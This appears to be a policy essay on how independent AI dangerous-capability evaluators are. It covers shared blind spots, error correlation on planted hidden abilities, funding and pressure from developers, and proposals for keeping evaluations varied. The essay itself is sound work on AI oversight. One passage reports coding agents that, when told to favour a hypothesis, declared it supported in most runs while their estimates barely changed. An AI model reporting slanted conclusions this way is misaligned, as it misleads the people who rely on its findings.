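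Suppose releasing an AI model does 100 units of harm to society if it has a dangerous ability and none if it does not, while holding it back does 60 units either way. Maximin would hold it back, because the worst outcome is then 60 rather than 100. Minimax regret would release it, because a mistaken release does only 40 units more harm than holding back, while a needless delay does 60 more than release. If the possible harm from release were 1,000 units, both rules would hold the model back. Evaluators can supply the range of possible abilities, but society should decide how much weight each harm gets.

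Under minimax regret, the best choice is often to spread risk by giving different treatments to different parts of a population. The equivalent for an AI model would be a partial release. This makes sense for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, but it protects much less against a biological attack, where a single user with access could be enough.

Neither rule can account for a possibility that nobody has listed. Manski acknowledges that decision theory assumes people can list all the possible states of the world, and a shared blind spot is a state they have left out. If A, B and C all test only written answers, keeping their results separate preserves their disagreements but does not show what the AI model could do with laboratory equipment.

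## How to measure whether evaluators are independent

Anyone who wants to discount near-duplicate evaluators, or to hire a second evaluator unlike the first, needs to know how alike evaluators are. Researchers can count the parts that two evaluations share, compare the evaluators' results on the same AI models, or compare their errors on cases with known answers. Climate scientists have tried all three methods on climate models, but nobody seems to have applied them systematically to the organisations that run dangerous-capability evaluations.

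These methods measure methodological independence. Institutional independence needs other evidence, mostly about contracts, money and staff.

### Counting shared parts

To count shared parts, researchers need a description of each evaluation that is detailed enough to fill in a checklist covering all seven steps, from the threat scenario to the decision. Items might include "assumes a novice attacker", "runs in Inspect", "allows web search" and "counts refusals as failures". A common measure of overlap is the Jaccard index:

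similarity = choices both evaluators made ÷ choices at least one of them made

Suppose evaluator A ticks 12 items on the checklist, evaluator B ticks 10, and 6 items appear in both sets. Together they ticked 16 different items (12 + 10 − 6), so their similarity is 6 ÷ 16, or about 0.38. Researchers can calculate this before either evaluator has tested anything, and the checklist shows which steps overlap.

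The index ignores items that both evaluators left blank, and those may matter most. If neither A nor B tests whether an AI model can operate laboratory software, they share a blind spot that doesn't raise their similarity. Li and colleagues found a gap of this kind when they reviewed 40 safety benchmarks, none of which tests whether an agent loses its safety instructions when software summarises a long run, although this has happened in real use. A checklist can include tests that nobody runs, but only if the people writing it think of them.

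Evaluators can also share an assumption even when their answers differ. Sato, who works at METR, wrote in 2025 that METR had set a limit of 2 million tokens because that seemed "high enough to not be a bottleneck", but that the choice might be out of date. The smaller of AISI's budgets for cyber tasks was 2.5 million tokens. A checklist would record these budgets as different, but tests run under either would miss an ability that appears only after tens of millions of tokens.

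Outsiders often can't fill in the checklist at all. According to a summary by UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute argues for openness about methods but would withhold sensitive biological and cyber tasks, because publishing them could help attackers and spoil the tests. The tasks are probably the most important part to compare, as METR's change of framework suggested. Reporting the overlap at each step is therefore better than giving a single total that counts a shared logging tool as heavily as a shared set of tasks, which would mislead.

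### Comparing results on the same AI models

If two evaluators have tested the same versions of several AI models, with the same access, researchers can calculate the correlation between the evaluators' scores. With more than two evaluators, they can use Kendall's W, which Li and colleagues used to compare safety rankings. Neither calculation requires the evaluators to reveal their tasks.

A high correlation between two evaluators' results is hard to interpret. If the AI models range from very weak to very strong, competent evaluators will rank them in much the same order even if they are independent. Comparing only AI models of similar ability reduces this problem, but each evaluator then needs many more cases to measure the smaller differences.

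A low correlation between evaluators may only mean that the measurements are noisy. Li and colleagues gave each model 50 cases from AgentHarm, the benchmark of harmful requests. GPT-5.4 behaved unsafely in 4% of them (95% interval 1–13%) and GLM-5.1 in 12% (6–24%). These intervals overlap, as do those of most of the other models, so much of the ranking could be due to chance. Two identical evaluators could have produced quite different rankings from samples of this size.

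The evaluators may also have measured different things. Grok 4.20 was the least safe AI model on two of the four benchmarks and the safest on AgentDojo, which tests resistance to hidden instructions. Evaluators that use the same tasks and software can look unrelated if their scoring rules differ, as METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest.

### Comparing errors where the answer is known

The most direct evidence comes from cases where someone knows the right answer, such as abilities developers have planted in AI models and hidden behind a password. Suppose evaluators A and B each look for 100 planted abilities and each miss 20.

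| | B misses | B finds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| A finds | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

If their misses were independent, they would both miss about 4 (100 × 0.2 × 0.2). They actually both missed 15. The correlation between their errors is

correlation = (p_AB − p_A·p_B) ÷ √[p_A(1 − p_A)·p_B(1 − p_B)]

Here p_A and p_B are the shares each evaluator missed, and p_AB is the share both missed. This gives (0.15 − 0.04) ÷ 0.16, or about 0.69, so the pair's effective number is only about 1.2.

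But some abilities may be hard for anyone to find. Suppose that half the cases are hard and each evaluator misses 38% of them, while each misses only 2% of the easy half. Each still misses 20 in all. If their misses were independent within each half, both evaluators would miss about 7 of the same cases (50 × 0.38² + 50 × 0.02²) instead of 4. Shared difficulty therefore accounts for about 3 of the 11 unexpected joint misses. The correlation within the hard and easy groups is about 0.61, compared with 0.69 across all cases.

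In this example, most of the dependence remains after correcting for difficulty, but that might not be true if the dependence were weaker. Without the correction, two evaluators whose misses were completely independent within each group would still appear to have a correlation of 0.20.

The correction can go wrong. Suppose the 50 "hard" abilities all involve operating laboratory software, and A and B both use written questions. If a third evaluator with a simulated laboratory finds those abilities as easily as the rest, they were hard only for evaluators who relied on written questions. The correction then wrongly discounts a blind spot that A and B share.

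### How the baseline changes the estimate

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, by Jo and colleagues, examines this problem using two datasets of AI models' answers to multiple-choice questions, though the argument also applies to evaluators. The first dataset contains answers from 72 models to 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. The second contains answers from 451 models, most of them openly available, to 11,994 harder questions, usually with ten options each.

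The researchers first predicted how often each AI model should be right if all the AI models were independent. Their formula comes from educational testing:

chance of a correct answer = Φ(a × θ + d)

θ is the AI model's ability, d is how easy the question is, and a is how sharply the question separates strong AI models from weak ones. Φ is a standard curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers subtracted the predictions from the actual results and calculated the correlations between what was left.

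Letting d vary between questions removed most of the correlation found when every question had the same d, and for some pairs the correlation became slightly negative.

The choice of AI models mattered as much, and a simpler experiment shows why. The researchers trained 57 small programs to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and the rest used two other methods. When the researchers analysed only the random forests, the programs' errors seemed unrelated, because any case they all got wrong looked like a hard case. The errors the random forests shared became visible when the researchers added the programs that got some of those cases right.

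Jo and colleagues prove that, for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some baseline explains all the agreement. The proof treats each possible pattern of results as its own kind of question. In the example of A and B, researchers could sort the 100 abilities into those that both missed, only A missed, only B missed and both found. Within each group the results are certain, so no correlation is left. That baseline is useless in practice because it just restates the results. But less extreme baselines work the same way, and each extra cause that researchers allow for either explains away more of the dependence or leaves it unchanged. A very simple baseline has the opposite fault, because it makes monoculture appear almost everywhere.

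They also show that fewer explanations fit the data when the AI models and questions are more varied. The bound on the error in the estimated abilities and difficulties shrinks with the square root of a measure of that variety, so four times the variety halves the bound. A more complete monoculture is therefore harder to measure, because there is less variety in the data.

Jo and colleagues advise researchers to choose a varied set of AI models and questions, and to decide from theory, before looking at the data, which causes of agreement should not count as evidence of monoculture. They then recommend repeating the calculation under every reasonable baseline and investigating any conflicting results. In their larger dataset, the AI models fell into two clusters, which corresponded more closely to the models' developers than to the subjects the models were good at. Jo and colleagues conclude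 that this dataset contains some monoculture, but they could not tell whether the smaller one does.

An honest report on evaluators would have to disclose its choices in the same way: which evaluators, AI models and cases it included and why, how the right answers were established, which common causes it excused, and how it measured difficulty. For A and B, it would give a correlation of 0.69 before allowing for difficulty and 0.61 after, both with a margin of error of roughly 0.2. If the difficulty estimates came only from evaluators who use written questions, readers would need to know that too.

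### Giving many teams the same question

In a many-analysts study, several teams get the same data and question but choose their own methods. In the best-known example, 73 research teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with two AI agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent did the study 20 times, with the same instructions, internet access and no memory of earlier runs. The paper compared the results with those of 20 of the human teams, chosen at random.

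Researchers recorded 174 yes-or-no choices for each statistical analysis, such as whether it covered a particular country, and calculated the Jaccard index for every pair of analyses.

| Pair of analyses | Median similarity |
|---|---|
| Both by human teams | About 0.45 |
| Both by Claude Code | About 0.45 |
| Both by Codex | 0.70 |
| Claude Code and Codex | 0.55 |
| Human team and Codex | 0.45 |
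| Human team and Claude Code | 0.38 |

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the diversity of the human teams. That fits the average number of analyses per study, which was 18 for Codex, 16 for the human teams and 53 for Claude Code. But Codex's analyses were much more similar to one another than the human teams' were, as measured by the Jaccard index. Evaluators who let the same coding agent design their tests might also become more alike, though 20 runs of one agent are not equivalent to 20 organisations using it.

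Most analyses by all three groups found no clear effect of immigration. The groups generally agreed, except on a combined scale of support for social policy, where both agents differed from the human teams in the same direction. The researchers suspect that both agents built the scale from a more uniform set of survey questions. The agents could have made the same error, but nobody knows the true effect of immigration, so the human teams may have been wrong instead.

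Alizadeh and colleagues also told the agents to choose the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but it declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. Codex did so in 5 runs, up from 3. Claude Code also cited a decision rule from its own plan less often in its conclusions, in 2 runs instead of 10. Two teams with the same scores could reach opposite conclusions about danger, so a comparison of evaluators should collect their measurements separately from their verdicts.

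An authority could run a similar study of AI evaluators. It would give several teams the same AI model, access, deadline and question, such as "could this AI model help a novice to make a virus?", but would not supply tasks or software. Each team would submit its plan and danger threshold before starting, and the teams would not confer. If the AI model also contained planted abilities, the authority could compare the teams' plans, results and errors in a single exercise. It could also randomly assign half the teams to use an official suite and check whether their errors became more alike than those of the other half.

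### How much data a usable estimate needs

The 100 planted abilities in the example are enough to show that A and B make related errors. Narrowing the margin of error to 0.1 would take about 325 abilities. Weak dependence is harder to detect. By a standard approximation, a study needs about 200 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, and about 800 for a correlation of 0.1. Correlations this small still matter, because a correlation of 0.2 limits the effective number of evaluators to five, however many there are.

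Small studies can easily mislead. If two independent evaluators each miss four of 20 planted abilities, there is a 16% chance that they share at least two of those misses, which would look like a correlation of 0.38 or more. Good evaluators are also harder to compare than poor ones because they have fewer misses in common to study. If each misses only 5 abilities in 100, they will share at most five misses and probably none.

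Developers could save work by planting several abilities in each AI model, but an evaluator who handles one model badly may miss every ability planted in it. If an evaluator's misses within the same model have a correlation of 0.25, then 100 abilities spread evenly over 20 models provide roughly as much information as 50 abilities planted in 50 separate models.

Comparing evaluators' results instead of their errors requires many AI models. If two evaluators have scored only five, their scores must have a correlation of about 0.88 before researchers can rule out chance at the usual 5% level. The threshold falls to 0.58 with 12 models and 0.36 with 30.

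Ordinary evaluations won't soon produce enough comparable results to measure whether evaluators are independent. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023, only two of them from the past year. Other evaluators have tested some of the same AI models, but often with different access and for different dangers.

A study with planted abilities would not have to wait for new releases, but it would be a lot of work. Planting 200 abilities, at five per AI model, would take 40 models. The EU Code's reasonable minimum for most evaluations is 20 business days, so a team testing one model at a time would need more than three years. Automatic tests would be much faster, but they would leave out most of the elicitation, where shared assumptions have already caused problems.

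There are also few evaluators to study. The international network has ten members, according to NAAIMES, and private evaluators add a few more. Eight evaluators would form 28 pairs. Abramowitz and colleagues mention a rough rule of ten data points per climate model for simple regressions. By that rule, a study of eight evaluators would need at least 80 cases, and more if the cases are related. Today's evaluators could probably manage that many and find out whether their errors are strongly related on average, but they are unlikely to learn whether the correlation between a particular pair's errors is 0.1 or 0.3.

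More cases would not help if all the evaluators were alike, because the failures they shared would still look like hard cases. A few outsiders, such as penetration testers or laboratory biologists who have never used the standard suites, might add more information than another hundred planted abilities. It would also make sense to start with the parts that are easy to test, for example by repeating Kohli's comparison of AI judges on the models that evaluators use to grade their own tests.

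### Measuring freedom from pressure

A study with planted abilities would not detect pressure from developers, because no company's product is at stake in it. An evaluator who softens findings about real clients could still get an excellent score. To judge institutional independence, outsiders need to know who pays, who chooses the evaluator, how deep the evaluator's access is and how long it lasts, whether the developer can review or redact the report, whether the evaluator can publish freely, and how staff move between developer and evaluator.

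METR discloses more about its funding than most organisations. It says it is funded mainly by donations and has taken no money from AI companies, though it uses significant free access to their models. It no longer accepts donations from employees of leading AI companies, though Elizabeth Barnes of METR wrote in an earlier forum post that it was open to them within limits. METR also receives funding from AISI and has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. Those sources don't create a conflict when METR tests a company's model, but they might if it criticised an official suite.

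METR worked with the developer on 12 of its 15 evaluation reports. Comparing these with the other three, which involved no company, might reveal the effect of pressure, but those three were all about AI models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Any difference in tone could come from the models rather than from pressure.

The terms of access vary even for the same evaluator. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had less control over the pilot than OpenAI had over METR's later report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The table compares both with the EU Code's rules for independent testing after release.

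| | GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation | Pilot with four companies | EU Code, after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | No fee; free access | No fee; free access | Free access |
| Depth of access | Final version, "railfree" version and raw reasoning | Most capable internal AI models, raw reasoning and nonpublic information | Most capable version and the one with the fewest safeguards |
| Length | Unknown | Four-week assessment window | Unknown |
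| Developer's power over the report | Review and approval | Redaction of its own nonpublic information | No retaliation; normally no delay beyond 30 business days |
| Developer's way out | Unknown | Silent exit before it approved any disclosure | Exemption if "similarly safe or safer" |

On paper, the Code best protects evaluators' freedom to publish. But METR had access to internal AI models during the pilot, while evaluators under the Code's rules would not get access until after release. A single independence score would hide this trade-off. It could also let generous access offset a developer's power to block a conclusion, even though that power alone may make a reassuring report hard to trust.

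In its statement on the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". In its account of the pilot, METR also describes pressures that don't appear in any contract. It relies on good relations with the companies, so it rarely fought over redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions, which it stands by. Outsiders can't check what METR left out, but they know more than they would about an evaluator that disclosed nothing about such pressures.

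Reports can at least describe what a developer removed. Sato listed the redactions from METR's report on GPT-5 and said that none of them affected the conclusions. They included long extracts of the model's reasoning and some details of a checklist of assurances. Critical findings are also useful evidence of independence. In May, METR (2026) publicly concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a survey about how people used the model. This shows that METR is willing to criticise a company whose cooperation it needs, but we can't tell from it how often METR decides not to.

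No one seems to publish figures on staff movement between evaluators and AI developers. An evaluator could publish the share of its staff who, in the previous two years, worked for a developer it tests, and the number who left to join one. Barnes writes that pay at AI companies makes it harder for METR to recruit. The prospect of such a job could influence even evaluators who never move. People who do move take their methods with them, so staff movement can also reduce methodological independence.

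Access terms can also make evaluators less independent. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) lists "methodological independence" among the possible benefits of outside assessments. But OpenAI gave METR a guide for outside assessors on setting up OpenAI's Codex software. Such a guide can improve elicitation, since developers usually know best how to get good work from their AI models. However, an outside evaluator who uses only the developer's software will probably miss any capabilities it fails to bring out.

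## How to keep evaluators independent

Hiring separate teams doesn't guarantee independent results, even if the teams never speak to one another. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) showed this with programmers. Engineers had proposed running several versions of a safety-critical program side by side and accepting the majority's answer, a method called N-version programming. Its advocates expected very high reliability because they assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

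### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson had students at two universities, in Virginia and California, write 27 versions of one program from the same specification, without discussing the work with each other. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers accepted each version only after it passed 200 test cases. They then ran all 27 on the same million cases and compared the output with that of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

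Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from independent programs with the same failure rates. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson analysed appeared in programs from both universities, so working at different institutions did not stop the students from making the same mistakes.

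Redundancy still helped. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that a single program failed on 0.07% of cases on average, while a majority of three failed on about 0.004%. Voting therefore cut failures by a factor of about 18. If the failures had been independent, the factor would have been more than 600.

Knight and Leveson were replying to Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students, who blamed a casual programming process, too little testing and a problem too small to allow much diversity. In their own experiment, these critics had removed 82 faults from six programs before acceptance and found only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson answered that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and that the Los Angeles experiment had not tested whether failures were independent.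 Its 64-page specification also dictated many of the algorithms, which made the programs more alike. A later NASA-led study with 20 programs from four universities also rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent.

The NASA result is good evidence for the narrow claim that independence cannot be assumed, but it doesn't show how often other programs, let alone AI evaluators, fail together. The original experiment used students and short programs, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had set.

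Researchers have suggested that software engineers copy hardware designers, who look for failures that could affect every copy of a component and change the design to prevent them. An AI authority could do the same by listing the assumptions that most evaluators share, such as written tasks, a customary computing budget or AI graders, and, for each one, paying at least one team to work without it. The differences have to be real, though. In one experiment, programmers worked from specifications in three languages, but the same person had written all three.

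### A common core with room around it

Nobody seems to have measured how well any policy preserves variety among dangerous-capability evaluations, so the case for each option rests on reasoning and on experience in other fields.

An authority could require a small common core of tests and reserve part of every evaluation, perhaps a third of the staff time, for tests that the evaluator designs. The core would make results comparable across AI models, and evaluators would use their own tests to look for what the core misses. Small evaluators would need people who can design tests as well as run them. Some might only reword the official tasks. The authority could make that harder by asking each evaluator to state beforehand which assumption behind the core tests its own tests do not make.

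Rules can also specify the evidence and leave the method open, as the EU's Code of Practice largely does. For example, a rule might require evaluators to show that ten times the computing budget would not change their conclusion, without saying which tasks to use. Evaluators could then replace an immature method when they found a better one. Similarly, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard criteria and a standard process, but would let auditors choose their own metrics, elicitation methods and definition of success.

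Open rules are expensive to enforce because officials need enough expertise to judge unfamiliar evidence. Brundage and colleagues warn that overly flexible standards encourage developers to shop for a favourable opinion and auditors to cut corners, while rigid ones turn into box-ticking. A rule's scope also matters. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A rule that required only evidence about written biological advice could fail in the same way, even if evaluators could choose their own methods.

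### Keeping a suite from going stale

Private tasks that change regularly protect a suite from developers who train on the answers. Brundage and colleagues propose that developers promise not to view, keep or train on the tasks. Evaluators could also plant recognisable text in the tasks to check later whether an AI model had trained on them. Software can let a developer and an evaluator hide their material from each other, but Anthropic and AISI have tried it only on small systems that were not in public use.

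Revising the tasks and keeping them secret has the usual drawbacks, although carrying some tasks over would keep results comparable from year to year. New tasks also won't remove a blind spot if they all follow the old design.

An expiry date on an official suite would force the authority to review its design. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusion to lapse when its assumptions no longer hold, and an authority could treat official suites the same way. A suite might lose its official status after a year unless a rerun with a much larger computing budget, better tools and a few new kinds of task gave similar results. Such a check would have exposed the outdated budgets in cyber evaluations.

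The review would take up experts' time, and officials might come to renew the suite automatically, or might let it lapse without a replacement. A sensible default would be to let evaluators keep using an expired suite if they justify the choice themselves.

To guard against software faults, an authority could maintain a second evaluation framework and rerun a sample of tasks in it. METR's comparison of Vivaria and Inspect shows that this is practical. The main burden is keeping engineers familiar with software that few people use. That burden may be shrinking, since *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that language models have made it much cheaper to write extra versions of a program. But if the same coding agent wrote both frameworks, they could contain the same mistakes.

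A second framework is useful only for finding disagreements. Knight and Leveson argued that comparing two versions of a program misses the errors that both versions make. They were responding to some engineers who had proposed counting any answer the two versions agreed on as correct.

### Paying for what the official suite misses

Grants could pay for methods that no client would otherwise buy. The European think tank interface has asked the EU's AI Office and member states to build up outside assessment through competitions and grants. More money would increase capacity, but would add variety only if funders chose projects for using different methods. They might pay for laboratory trials or for penetration testers from outside the field.

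Many of these projects would find nothing. Applicants might exaggerate minor differences, and reviewers from the same small field might prefer familiar proposals. Funders could ask each applicant which shared assumption the project would avoid, then test the finished method on AI models with planted abilities.

An authority could instead reward anyone who demonstrates a dangerous ability that the official suite missed. Software companies have long paid outsiders for finding security flaws, and Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* argues that general-purpose AI lacks the equivalent rewards, reporting systems and legal protections. The authority would pay only for results. It would also collect confirmed misses, which are scarce and useful for judging how good a suite is.

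The prize scheme would attract false claims and trivial variations on known attacks, so someone would have to check each submission. An open contest to find biological dangers could spread dangerous knowledge, so it would have to be limited to vetted teams. People could also hold back a discovery until the prize rose.

An authority with little money would probably do best to start with rewards and evaluator-designed tests, because both directly target what the official suite misses. Private tasks, expiry dates and a second framework mostly keep an existing suite reliable.

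### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Varied methods are of little use if a developer can choose a lenient evaluator or suppress the report. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Institutional safeguards are meant to prevent this, but they would not stop separate evaluators from making the same mistake, as students at two universities did about cosines.

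One safeguard is to have a third party assign evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, match them with audits and collect fees from companies that opt in. Auditors would then not need to please a developer to get their next job. But a developer could avoid scrutiny by not opting in. The clearinghouse could also narrow testing by accrediting only auditors whose methods looked familiar.

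Pooled fees would reduce assessors' financial dependence on the companies they assess. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that each leading company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, or about $10 million to $50 million at the time. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and would rotate those who worked with a single company. They cite the energy company Enron, whose auditor earned millions from it in consulting fees and overlooked signs of fraud before the company collapsed.

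The proposed fund would also keep a list of approved evaluation methods, which could change over time. Such a list could in effect become an official suite. To prevent that, the fund could assign each important AI model at least two evaluators that use different methods.

Evaluators have asked for several of these protections. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on developers to admit several outside organisations with different viewpoints and let them report their disagreements. Under its conditions, evaluators would have full editorial control, a direct line to the board and the same access as a company's highly privileged staff. Companies could redact reports only temporarily and for reasons such as security or privacy. The letter also calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for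 funding that continues after an unflattering finding.

Giving auditors deep access could expose trade secrets or let an attacker steal an AI model. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices. They also want auditors to count an unjustified refusal of access against the company, as financial auditors do.

A proposal led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) covers a company's security and safety decisions as well as tests of its AI models. It sets out four levels of assurance. It recommends the lowest, which matches the best current practice, for all leading AI developers, and calls for the most advanced companies to reach the second soon. The top two are not yet feasible, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. A separate oversight body, modelled on the one that inspects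 American financial auditors, could withdraw an auditor's credentials.

Brundage and colleagues also wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards payment systems that don't make auditors depend on the companies they audit. Instead, the six companies in the White House accord have each agreed to hire an auditor by that date. They also aim to have independent board committees review compliance by the end of January, according to Stan. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, correctly points out that the accord doesn't say who may carry out assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's company sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter qualifications.

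Independence is hard to define. The checklist in the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard asks whether evaluation staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that this overlooks people who have just left a company or are about to join one. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the checklist answer was still "No". METR disclosed this itself, so the problem was the question more than secrecy. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

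Bak-Coleman adds that AEF-1 can't remove the pressure on evaluators who hope to be invited back. A legal right of access would reduce that pressure, because a developer could not punish an evaluator by shutting it out. Lawmakers would need to give that right to a varied group of evaluators, or it would protect only the established ones.

Legal protection has to cover honest mistakes without excusing careless work. Most auditors are far smaller than AI developers, and Brundage and colleagues fear that the risk of a lawsuit will deter them from auditing the most dangerous systems. They propose protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. But if a court took "established practice" to mean the official suite, evaluators would have a legal reason not to try other tests.

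### Which laws contain these safeguards

The EU's Code already covers access, retaliation and publication after release, but it still lets the developer choose who evaluates a model before release.

In Congress, licences under the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act could exclude firms that are unqualified or have conflicts of interest. But licensing a firm does not by itself determine who chooses it, who pays it or what it may publish. Nor does using independent verification organisations, as in the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act. The SAFE AI Act's use of government evaluators would at least stop developers from choosing their own evaluators.

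*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues that New York's law on advanced AI needs a firm requirement for outside assessment and that confidentiality agreements should never keep the findings from regulators.

### Too few experts, too many secrets

The shortage of experts is a serious objection, and no policy will solve it quickly. Many specialists hold shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other specialists take part if they disclosed their shares. Recent employees could do narrow technical jobs. Universities could supply more people, who would need some extra training.

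Even ordinary limits on income from a single client are hard to apply in such a small market. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. An AI auditor whose only clients were the six companies in the White House accord, all paying equal fees, would get about 17% of its income from each.

Specialists can work for several teams at once, which uses their time better but makes the teams more alike. An authority should therefore check who does the work before it counts two organisations as independent.

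Security also requires that only vetted teams handle the most dangerous biological and cyber tasks, so testing in those areas will be less varied than in others. Evaluators can still disclose some information about their methods. *AI Gatekeepers* (2026) proposes publishing it in aggregate, alongside short certificates or scores for individual cases. Outsiders could then see whether evaluators' methods were converging, without learning what the tasks were.

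Unfamiliar methods will vary in quality. An authority can limit the damage by treating a new method's alarming results as warnings to be checked, but not counting its results towards clearing an AI model until it has found enough planted abilities. Accreditation could set minimum standards for staff and record-keeping. To measure quality, Brundage and colleagues suggest checking whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. That is a fair test of how auditors interpret evidence, but using agreement to judge how they gather it would penalise the one team that found what the others had missed.

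Developers may also choose the most lenient evaluator, and a greater variety of methods would give them more to choose from. The best answer is for a third party to assign evaluators. Where developers still choose, they could be required to register every evaluation before it starts, so that they couldn't quietly drop an unfavourable one. Neither measure works if the scheme is voluntary and the developer doesn't join.

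### How to divide ten teams

Suppose an authority can pay for ten evaluation teams. All ten could run the official suite, or six could run it while the other four each used a distinct method. As in the earlier example, teams using the official suite all miss the same 10% of dangers, and each misses 20% overall. Their other misses are independent. Each distinct method misses 40% of dangers, independently of every other team, and does no worse on the dangers that the official suite's teams all miss. All the teams cost the same, none raises false alarms, and one team's finding is enough to establish a danger.

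If all ten teams test the same AI model, the chance that they all miss a danger is:

ten official teams: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111¹⁰ ≈ 10%

six official, four distinct: (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111⁶) × 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.26%

The mixed group misses about 39 times fewer dangers, even though each of its four new methods is much worse on its own. Most of the benefit comes from the first replacements. Replacing one official team with a distinct one lowers the share of dangers missed from 10% to 4%, and replacing two lowers it to 1.6%. If distinct methods cost twice as much, the authority could afford only two alongside the six official teams, but the group would still miss only 1.6%.

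An authority with many AI models to test has to divide the teams among them. The table shows the average share of dangers missed when ten teams are assigned one each to ten AI models, two each to five, or all to one. When each AI model gets two teams, the authority pairs each team that uses a distinct method with an official team.

| Teams per AI model | Ten official | Six official, four distinct (each misses 40%) | Six official, four distinct (each misses 60%) |
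|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 | 11.1% | 8.6% | 11.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.26% | 1.3% |

If only one team tests each AI model, ten official teams are the better choice, because there is no second team to catch what a weaker method misses. If two teams test each model, the mixed group is better only if each distinct method misses fewer than 56% of dangers, because a second official team would miss 56% of the dangers that the first had missed.

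Ten official teams would also do better than the mixed group if the suite had no blind spot and all its misses were independent. They would then miss about one danger in ten million and the mixed group about one in 600,000, but this difference is too small to matter.

A mixed group's extra false alarms could outweigh its advantage in catching dangerous AI models. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and each official team wrongly flags 1% of harmless models while each distinct method wrongly flags 5%. If all ten teams tested each of 1,000 models, ten official teams would miss 10 dangerous models and wrongly flag 86 harmless ones, while the mixed group would miss fewer than one but wrongly flag 210. The official group would then be better if missing a dangerous model did less than about 13 times as much harm as a false alarm. A check that caught 99% of false alarms would cut the wrongly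 flagged models to about one for the official group and two for the mixed group.

The most doubtful assumption is that the four distinct methods fail independently. If all four teams used the same alternative method, and it had its own blind spot covering 30% of dangers, the mixed group would miss 3% of dangers instead of 0.26%. If half of the official blind spot consisted of attacks that nobody had thought of, no mixture of methods could miss less than 5% of dangers. And if the four methods missed everything in the official blind spot, the authority would have given up some comparability without catching any more dangers. It could check for that problem before hiring the four teams by trying their methods on abilities that the official suite had already missed.
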